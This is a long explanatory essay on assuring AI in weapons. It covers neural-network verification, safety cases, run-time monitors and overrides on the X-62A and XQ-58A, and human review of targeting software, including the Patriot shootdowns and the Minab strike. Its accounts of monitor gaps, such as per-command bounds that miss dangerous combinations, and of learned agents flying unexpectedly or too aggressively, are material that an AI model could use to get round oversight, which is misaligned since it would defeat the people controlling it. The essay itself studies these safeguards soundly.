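The method relies on the simplicity of the units. Each one adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns. A tiny network shows why. Let *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

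output = max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*).

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit alone can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives only a limit of 2. The proof is easy if we split it into two cases. When *x* is larger, the second unit is off and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. When *y* is larger, the first unit is off and the output is *y* − *x*, which is also at most 1.

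Two units needed one split, but 300 units could in principle have 2^300 patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs are practical because they combine quick estimates with as few splits as possible. Even so, Katz's team needed hours to answer some questions and ran out of time on others.

Tools have improved a lot since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark of networks that classify small photographs and are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. The best program, α-β-CROWN, settled 175 of the 200 questions, with 137 proofs and 38 counterexamples. Proving a claim is usually harder than refuting it, because a single bad input is enough to refute it. On another benchmark, the program PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs.

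The verification programs can also be wrong. In a test of seven programs on 1,080 questions about text classifiers, CORA was penalized for one wrong answer and SobolBox for 403. A false proof is much more dangerous than a false counterexample, because an engineer can easily expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof provides no input to run.

### Nobody can write down "enemy tank"

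The main obstacle to using proof on a weapon is describing the relevant inputs mathematically, and faster tools will not remove it. ACAS Xu receives numbers, so a condition such as "an intruder within two kilometres on the left" can be stated directly in terms of its inputs. A recogniser receives the brightness of a few hundred thousand pixels. It has to be learned because nobody can specify in terms of pixels which pictures contain an enemy tank.

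Researchers usually prove that an image classifier's label for one photograph won't change if each pixel changes by no more than a fixed small amount. This rules out some attacks, such as adding faint noise to that photograph to change its label. But a net thrown over a tank changes the pixels far more than that, and a proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next. Even a developer with proofs for 10,000 photographs has tested only a sample of the images the classifier will have to label. The proofs also don't show that the labels are correct, so a tool could prove that a wrong label is stable.

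Defenders of formal methods reply that much of a drone's software is separate from the recogniser, and that engineers can precisely specify the parts that steer, arm the warhead and keep the aircraft within its area. Suppose a fixed-wing drone flying at 25 metres per second has to stay inside a mapped boundary. In a 45-degree banked turn its turning radius is about 64 metres, and it covers another 5 metres if the software takes 0.2 seconds to react. A program that always begins the turn at least 69 metres from the boundary will keep the drone inside in still air. Engineers can prove this for every heading and, more importantly, for every possible output of the recogniser, including a target 10 kilometres away.

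A proof that a drone will stay inside a boundary limits where a mistake can happen, but it doesn't make the drone any better at telling a lorry from an ambulance inside that boundary. The proof also depends on its assumptions. If it assumes the drone knows its position accurately, it offers no protection when a jammer corrupts the GPS signal. Wind and damage can also make the drone turn more widely than the proof assumes.

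Partial definitions can extend proof a little further into target selection. Nobody can define a tank precisely enough for a proof, but engineers can require that a target be at least five metres long and inside the assigned area before the weapon arms. If a laser rangefinder measures the length, ordinary software can enforce the rule, and a proof can cover it. If the measurement was right, the weapon would not arm against a person on foot, whatever the recogniser concluded. The length requirement would not protect a bus.

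### Putting the evidence into one argument

By this stage a developer might have test results for the recogniser, records of its training data, conventional evidence for the flight software and a proof about the boundary. A safety case organises this evidence. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this drone makes fewer than one false engagement per 1,000 launches over open farmland in summer", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. It also states the assumptions, so a reviewer can see that the proof relies on the drone's position being correct and ask what happens under jamming.

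Confidence in the main claim can be lower than confidence in each of the smaller claims that support it. Suppose the main claim needs five smaller claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent, depending on how far the doubts overlap. To be 95 percent confident in the main claim without assuming anything about overlap, the assessor needs 99 percent confidence in each of the five.

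Critics object that such percentages are a matter of judgement. For example, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues built a safety case for a detector of roadworks cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method converts those counts into 0.956 belief that the detector works, 0.043 disbelief and only 0.0008 uncertainty. These figures assume that the test pictures are a fair sample. The team wasn't sure that they were, so it added more uncertainty, choosing the amount by judgement because the counts could not determine it.

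That judgement can matter more than the data. An assessor who sees a 10 percent chance that the test pictures don't resemble the battlefield can be at most 90 percent sure of a claim that rests on them alone, even with a million pictures. If a colleague puts that chance at 30 percent, the limit is 70 percent. Rushby accepts that such probabilities express an assessor's beliefs, and he expects assessors to form them by going through the ways each piece of evidence could mislead.

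The critics are right that the final percentage depends on judgement, and an official shouldn't treat a safety case's 95 percent like the 95 percent from a series of launches without failures. But approving a weapon without a safety case requires the same judgements and leaves them unrecorded. The more practical worry is that the developer usually writes the case and wants the system approved. As a partial remedy, reviewers can raise what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and the developer has to answer them. For the drone, a reviewer might ask how many test pictures came from the sector where the brigade will fly, and how many of those showed civilian vehicles.

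## Monitors and limits that contain a wrong output

Even after testing, design records and proof, a learned component will sometimes be wrong when the weapon is in use. Engineers can tolerate that if something else on board stops the wrong output from doing harm. The most developed method is run-time assurance, in which a monitor overrides the learned component before it breaks a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority, so that it acts freely only while the conditions for its safety hold.

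### How the override works

American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, though it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved a student who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor was yelling at him over the radio to recover when the software rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

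The same loop can supervise a neural network. Many times a second, the network outputs a command, such as holding a dive. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the point the aircraft is about to reach and checks whether the aircraft would clear the ground. If so, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

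A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 290 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, and another 140 if it first needs a second to roll upright. The monitor therefore has to act while the jet is still 430 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues compare a late override to braking a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, when it is too late to avoid the crash.

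Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the evidence for the monitor or for a mapped boundary. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. A jet whose monitor took over every minute would be safe but couldn't complete a mission.

Unnecessary overrides can also lead to deaths indirectly. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16 system, leaving them without its protection. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had test pilots fly at the ground and recover when the pilots felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

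The backup is normally a conventional controller because engineers have to verify it in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking the backup's output during flight as well. They proved that neural networks supervised this way prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

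### The chance that both fail

A component with a monitor causes harm only when both fail on the same occasion:

P(harm) = P(component errs) × P(monitor misses the error, given that the component erred)

Suppose a drone's learned controller gives a dangerous command on 1 percent of flights and the monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous commands. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs on 0.01 × 0.01 of flights, or 1 in 10,000.

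The chance of harm on a flight is the controller's error rate times the monitor's miss rate, and the miss rate has to be the one for the errors this controller actually makes. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command on 1 percent of flights, and a fifth of those errors happen when ice blocks the airspeed sensor, which also feeds the monitor. If the monitor misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, it misses about a fifth overall, and harm follows on about 1 flight in 500. That is about twenty times the rate of 1 in 10,000 expected if the monitor's sensors always worked.

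Testers can measure the monitor's miss rate much faster by staging errors in a simulator than by waiting for them to occur in flight. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 error in 100 takes about 300 errors, all caught, and this controller needs 30,000 flights to produce them. Waiting for those errors saves no testing, because by the rule of three, 30,000 flights without harm would directly support a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 flights. In a simulator, testers can feed the monitor 300 dangerous commands within a day. The result is informative because a dive follows the same physics whatever caused it, but testers still have to vary the conditions, including iced sensors, or they will measure the wrong miss rate.

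### The X-62A dogfights

In September 2023, a learned controller, or agent, flew with such safeguards in mock dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base in California against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agent flew the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to let experimental software fly it. The Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the aircraft in a programme called Air Combat Evolution.

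The agents learned to fight in what the programme manager called "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights. The agents flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

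*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before the dogfights.) Engineers often made the changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or airborne, according to Aerospace America. Crews also switched between versions of an agent in the air, between mock fights.

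The rules for airliner software would not allow changes at that pace. The team could make them because it did not change the X-62A's older protection. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the team rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The 21 flights alone could not have supported that rating, because even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without an accident would show only that the accident rate was below about 13 percent per flight.

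Two safety pilots sat in the aircraft, and each could disengage the agent independently. Kohler reports that they never used the switch during the dogfights, and the programme manager said they never had to take control away. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation led test pilots to shut the agent off and end the test. The accounts may both be true, since a pilot can switch off an agent that is flying strangely even without having to. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, reports that pilots found the agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training.

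Officials measured trust as compliance with the rules human pilots follow. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that these rules covered the flight envelope, collision avoidance, combat training and clear avenues of fire. Officials declined to say who won, citing national security, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The Air Force secretary had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he didn't make clear whether he meant the live flights. The Air Force's announcement gave no count of safety trips or broken rules. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can fly a fighter safely with a monitor in place, but much weaker evidence about how well it fights or how often it would break a limit without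 one.

A year later the X-62A carried a gentler safeguard. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. In 14 test scenarios in September 2024, the pilot tried to break various combinations of a map boundary, an altitude floor and ceiling, and a 4 g limit. The software kept the aircraft within the boundary and the altitude limits every time, but the aircraft exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. The software used a simplified model of the controls that also left out wind, and its guarantees depend on how accurate that model is. The tests used a human pilot in place of a learned agent, which matters little for this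 kind of limit because the pilot was deliberately trying to break it.

### Aircraft without a safety pilot

Unlike the X-62A, an uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot aboard to take over. In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large drone, with three kinds of safeguard. The drone's computer kept each command within fixed bounds and would disable the agent if speed or altitude went outside set limits. The agent was also built to disable itself if it reached a limit, and a remote pilot could switch it off.

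*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports a pre-flight analysis that found gaps in this arrangement. Limiting each command separately does not stop a dangerous combination of commands, or a series of reversals that produces a growing oscillation. The team could not easily change the speed and altitude bounds, so it could test the automatic cut-off only by pushing the drone to its real limits. The remote pilot's "autonomy mode" indicator could also be on when the agent wasn't in control. Bowers and Thomas judged the safeguards effective but imperfect, and recommended doing such an analysis while designers can still change the system.

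The US Air Force's planned drone wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, separate the flight software, which keeps the aircraft in the air and carries out manoeuvres, from the mission software, which chooses the manoeuvres. General Atomics and Anduril build the first two aircraft, and both aircraft now accept mission software from other companies through a government-owned interface, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). In one set of trials, Anduril's aircraft switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-air, according to Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*.

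The Air Force wants to separate mission software from flight software mainly to avoid depending on one supplier. The split also suits run-time assurance, since engineers can put the limits on the flight side and replace the mission software without touching them. But the limits may not stay adequate, because new mission software may fly the aircraft in ways that the people who set the limits did not expect. The X-62A has begun to test updated limits on an outside company's agent, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

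These programmes have tested flying far more than target selection. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not use real sensors or face an uncooperative enemy. In April 2026 the Air Force tested an agent that used live infrared data. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, but its target was a T-38 training jet taking part in the test. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported in December 2026 that General Atomics' drone had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Such a target can test the release of a missile, but not whether the software can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

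### Limits on area, time and target

Weapon designers also use simpler limits that reduce the occasions on which an error could hurt someone, without requiring anyone to detect the error. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator.

Geographic boundaries keep the weapon away from things it shouldn't attack. In the earlier example, civilian vehicles were near the target on one launch in 20, and the recogniser made one false engagement per 1,000 launches. In a sector where they are near the target on one launch in 200, the same recogniser would make one per 10,000. The boundary also needs a margin for navigation errors. If a drone navigating without satellites drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, it could be 200 metres off after 10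 kilometres, so the boundary has to be at least 200 metres inside the edge of the permitted area.

Time limits help because information about a target goes stale. Suppose a scout reports a parked launcher, and the chance that it is still there halves every 20 minutes. After an hour the chance is one in eight, but as many civilian vehicles may be passing as before. A drone that keeps searching then has a shrinking chance of hitting the launcher but the same risk each minute of hitting a civilian vehicle.

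Self-destruction can end the danger from a weapon that has missed or lost contact. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms control treaty, requires that at most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, and after 120 days at most one in 1,000 may still work. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only one in 100 of those. The calculation is the same as for a component and its monitor. A battery that runs flat is a good backup because it doesn't share parts with the explosive charge that failed to go off. A drone that destroys itself over a town can still hurt people, so it may be better for it to disarm itself and come down in a field.

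Limits on target class work best when physical measurements separate the class from everything else. A ship's defence gun can be set to engage only objects that fly towards the ship at 300 metres per second and 10 metres above the water, which no airliner or fishing boat does. Broader limits are riskier. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. The British inquiry found that the jet's flight profile had matched the battery's very broad criteria for missiles that attack radars. An anti-ship weapon that accepts only vessels over 100 metres long will spare fishing boats but not necessarily ferries, which can be as long as warships.

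### Why no monitor checks identity

Flight monitors work because instruments measure height and speed directly and engineers can calculate which combinations lead to a crash. No instrument measures whether a lorry belongs to an army or is carrying refugees. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor can act as a simple alarm when engineers can specify what is unsafe. If they have only examples, the monitor has to predict from them whether the current input is safe, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the recogniser.

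A second recogniser could check the first, but it may make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends combining different algorithms or sensors, and *GURU* (2026) describes differently designed systems as the nuclear industry's established defence against shared software faults. A thermal camera might expose an inflatable decoy that fools a video camera, because the decoy has no hot engine. It wouldn't help much if the recogniser mistook an ambulance for a military vehicle, because both have hot engines.

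The achievable gains are modest. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example of an image recogniser that makes dangerous errors on 0.2 percent of images, or about 200 errors in a test of 100,000 images. If the monitor catches 85 of them, the developer can claim with 99.99 percent confidence only that it catches about 30 percent of such errors. This lowers the claimed rate of uncaught errors from 0.2 to 0.14 percent, whereas the flight monitor in the earlier example cut the rate a hundredfold.

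Stricter monitors reject more correct outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on a system that uses a camera to help aircraft land. Checks for unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar images reduced the system's score for remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but they scored 0.275 for lost availability, partly because they can reject images the network reads correctly.

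Armed forces have one fairly trustworthy way to identify their own aircraft. A transponder on the aircraft answers a coded radio signal, and a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, and civilian vehicles such as a farmer's lorry don't carry one.

A strike drone has a reasonable fallback, because breaking off an attack usually harms nobody. But it has no reliable signal for when to break off, so armed forces mostly leave that judgement to a human operator.

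## Human supervision as a safeguard

An operator who can reject a target does the same job as a run-time monitor, so the formula for a component and its monitor also applies to an operator, with the operator's miss rate in place of the monitor's. Suppose a recogniser picks the wrong object in 2 percent of its recommendations. If the operator catches nine in ten of those errors, 2 recommendations in 1,000 still lead to a wrong attack. If the operator catches only half, 10 in 1,000 do. An army that relies on operators therefore needs to know their miss rate as well as the recogniser's error rate. The US Army had never measured the operators' miss rate for its Patriot air defence system before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

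### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them into types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army psychologist John Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

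The first aircraft, a British Tornado, had a flight profile that matched the battery's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, and the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything was fired. A few days later the software falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. The tactical director, the officer directing the batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. The safeguard added after the first shootdown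 had depended on the tactical director remembering, under pressure, that a launcher in automatic mode could fire as soon as it was ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and one probably did. But two of Patriot's 11 total engagements hit friendly aircraft.

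Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000, a record that a crew could reasonably call reliable. But there were only nine missiles to find among all those flights, so even that low error rate made nearly one engagement in five a mistake. A crew deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know the share of engagements that are mistakes, which rises as real targets become rarer.

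The crews also had little information they could use to contradict the software. The Defense Science Board found that the coded radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries often had no access to data from other radars. The Army also admitted, in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

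*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and that this information never reached operator training. Crews practised fixed drills, the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and the prevailing culture stressed "trusting the system without question". The Army assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

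The Army later improved the software and added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. Hawley judged that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent when the Army tested the new version. A decade later, he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer.

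### From written rules to learned components

Patriot classified tracks using rules written by engineers, not a learned model, so investigators could compare the Tornado's flight with those rules and see why it matched. The crews had seconds to judge an output that was nearly always right, and very little practice with the cases in which it was wrong. An operator supervising a learned recogniser has the same problems, because they do not depend on how the software was made.

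A learned component makes supervision harder in one respect. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when they can trust a system and when to look more closely. Patriot's instructors could in principle have taught crews which flight profiles confused the software. Nobody can write an equivalent list of what confuses a learned recogniser, and retraining may change what confuses it. A crew that has spent a month learning that the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles may have to start again after an update.

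Supervision may be easier in one respect, because a person checking a recogniser's output can often look at the picture, whereas Patriot crews saw symbols on a display. This helps only if the picture is recent and clear enough and the person has time to look at it.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, rejecting software that is more reliable than one's own judgement, is called algorithm aversion. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task.

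Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could then change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

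After advice from the algorithm, an estimated 20 percent of people with the least background in AI switched, compared with 25 percent of those with a moderate amount and 16 percent of those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI without teaching them its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make operators worse supervisors than no course. However, the estimate for people with the most background rests on few participants, as only 25 answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

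Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because someone who switches to a correct recommendation has used the software well. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. No lives depended on the participants' answers, and a trained operator should have their own judgement to weigh against the software's, although Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were suitable subjects because junior personnel would do this kind of task.

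In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's advice when it was wrong about 8 percent of the time (95 percent interval 4 to 12), and the civilians 18 percent of the time (15 to 21).

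This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already better at the task in practice, with 77 percent correct against the civilians' 52 percent. Measures of AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not explain the difference in results. Cadets are also not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar experiments with sergeants and experienced officers.

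The 8 percent also leaves out some of the errors an operator would miss. It appears to be a share of all the rounds with wrong advice, but it counts only the cadets who abandoned a correct answer. A cadet who had misidentified the aircraft unaided and then received the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch, so the error would have gone through. If the cadets did as well in these rounds as in practice, 23 percent of the wrong recommendations would have matched the cadet's own answer and another 8 percent would have led a cadet to abandon a correct one, so roughly three in ten would have gone uncorrected. The estimate is uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit.

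Operators in a real headquarters might do worse than the participants, who had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting system usually shows its recommendation first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a recogniser good enough to field might be wrong one time in 50. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the recogniser may therefore lead operators to miss a larger share of its errors, so the combined system will probably improve by less than the recogniser does.

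The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which an army would want if the description were accurate. But in the experiment, both advisers were wrong equally often. Because the cadets relied on the description, a force that overstates its test results to its own operators will weaken their checking.

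People also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

### How many recommendations people can check

Even a very good checker can stop only the errors that he or she has time to look at. If *a* recommendations arrive per hour, and *n* people each need *s* seconds per check, they can check 3,600 × *n* / *s* per hour. The share they can examine is

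3,600 × *n* / (*a* × *s*),

or all of them if that number is greater than 1.

According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose 20 people work in two 12-hour shifts of ten and only check targets from Maven. Its capacity was 1,000 targets a day and later 5,000. As before, suppose 2 percent of the targets are wrong, or 100 in 5,000. The catch rates in the table are invented, but longer checks should catch more errors.

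| Time per check | Errors caught when checked | Share checked at 1,000 a day | Share checked at 5,000 a day | Wrong targets caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 100% | 58% | 35 |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 48% | 10% | 9 |

At 5,000 targets a day, the team catches fewer than half of the errors in each of the three settings. It catches the fewest with the most thorough check, because it gets through only a tenth of the list.

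The result also depends on whether the force attacks targets that nobody checked. With five-minute checks, the team examines 2,880 targets a day. If the force also attacks the unchecked targets, about 65 wrong targets get through. If it attacks only targets the team has approved, about 23 get through, but the force gives up more than 2,000 targets a day. Under the second rule, the speed of review limits the pace of the campaign, so commanders will want more reviewers or shorter checks.

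Reviewers face pressure to hurry before they reach full capacity. One person who needs five minutes on average per recommendation can handle 12 an hour. If recommendations arrive at random and some checks take longer than others, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(12 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number arriving per hour. That is 10 minutes when *a* is 6 and an hour when *a* is 11, by which time a mobile launcher may well have driven away.

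A sensible headquarters would spend more time reviewing some targets than others. If half of the 5,000 targets were in unpopulated areas, ten people could spend five minutes on each of the others and still have time to spare. But this works only if the targets are sorted correctly, and the sorting depends on the same records the reviewers are supposed to check.

### When software starts the action

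US doctrine is moving towards the rule under which targets go ahead even if no one has checked them. Under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, AI would start actions while people monitor, whereas today a person starts them. The Pentagon has not published the document, but *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says the doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

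The change resembles the difference between Patriot's two modes. When a person has to start each action, a recommendation waits until someone has time for it. When the software starts the action and a person monitors, an overloaded or distracted operator in effect approves it by not stopping it, so a long queue produces mistaken attacks instead of delays.

The document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It describes the direction the armed forces expect to take and does not yet order existing units to change. Critics think the existing system is already too fast. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics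 warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Some targeting experts hope that more software will help. For instance, a program could compare every proposed target with public maps and send the anomalies to a person. In the calculation above, reviewers could then spend their minutes on the targets where something looks wrong. They would also have a source of information independent of the military database.

### The Minab school strike

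On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October and said it was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Public knowledge of AI's role therefore comes mainly from officials who described the findings to Bloomberg.

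The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site, although satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The article adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

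The officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account and the reply from Maven's maker, Palantir. The company said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle targets.

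If the officials' account is right, the staff were relying on the software for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. The error was in the record of what the building was, so a more accurate recogniser would not necessarily have helped, nor would a reviewer who compared the target with the same database, however carefully. Someone with a recent satellite image and a few minutes to study it might well have caught the mistake. Palantir has since built tools to review the intelligence behind targets again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

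### A real check or a formality

Supporters of human review say it lets an army use a component that makes mistakes. A recogniser that is wrong one time in 50 would be unacceptable if it fired by itself, but may be useful if a competent person checks each recommendation. People can also use information the software lacks, such as a phone call from a unit that has just moved. The Defense Science Board recommended addressing Patriot's problems with more operator involvement and control. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has fallen out with the Pentagon over a similar point. The company insists that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

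Opponents reply that the operator's approval often changes only who gets blamed. Hawley writes that the long-standing requirement for "positive human control" of air defence systems had little effect in practice, and that developers and users considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Under the new targeting doctrine, commanders are likewise responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

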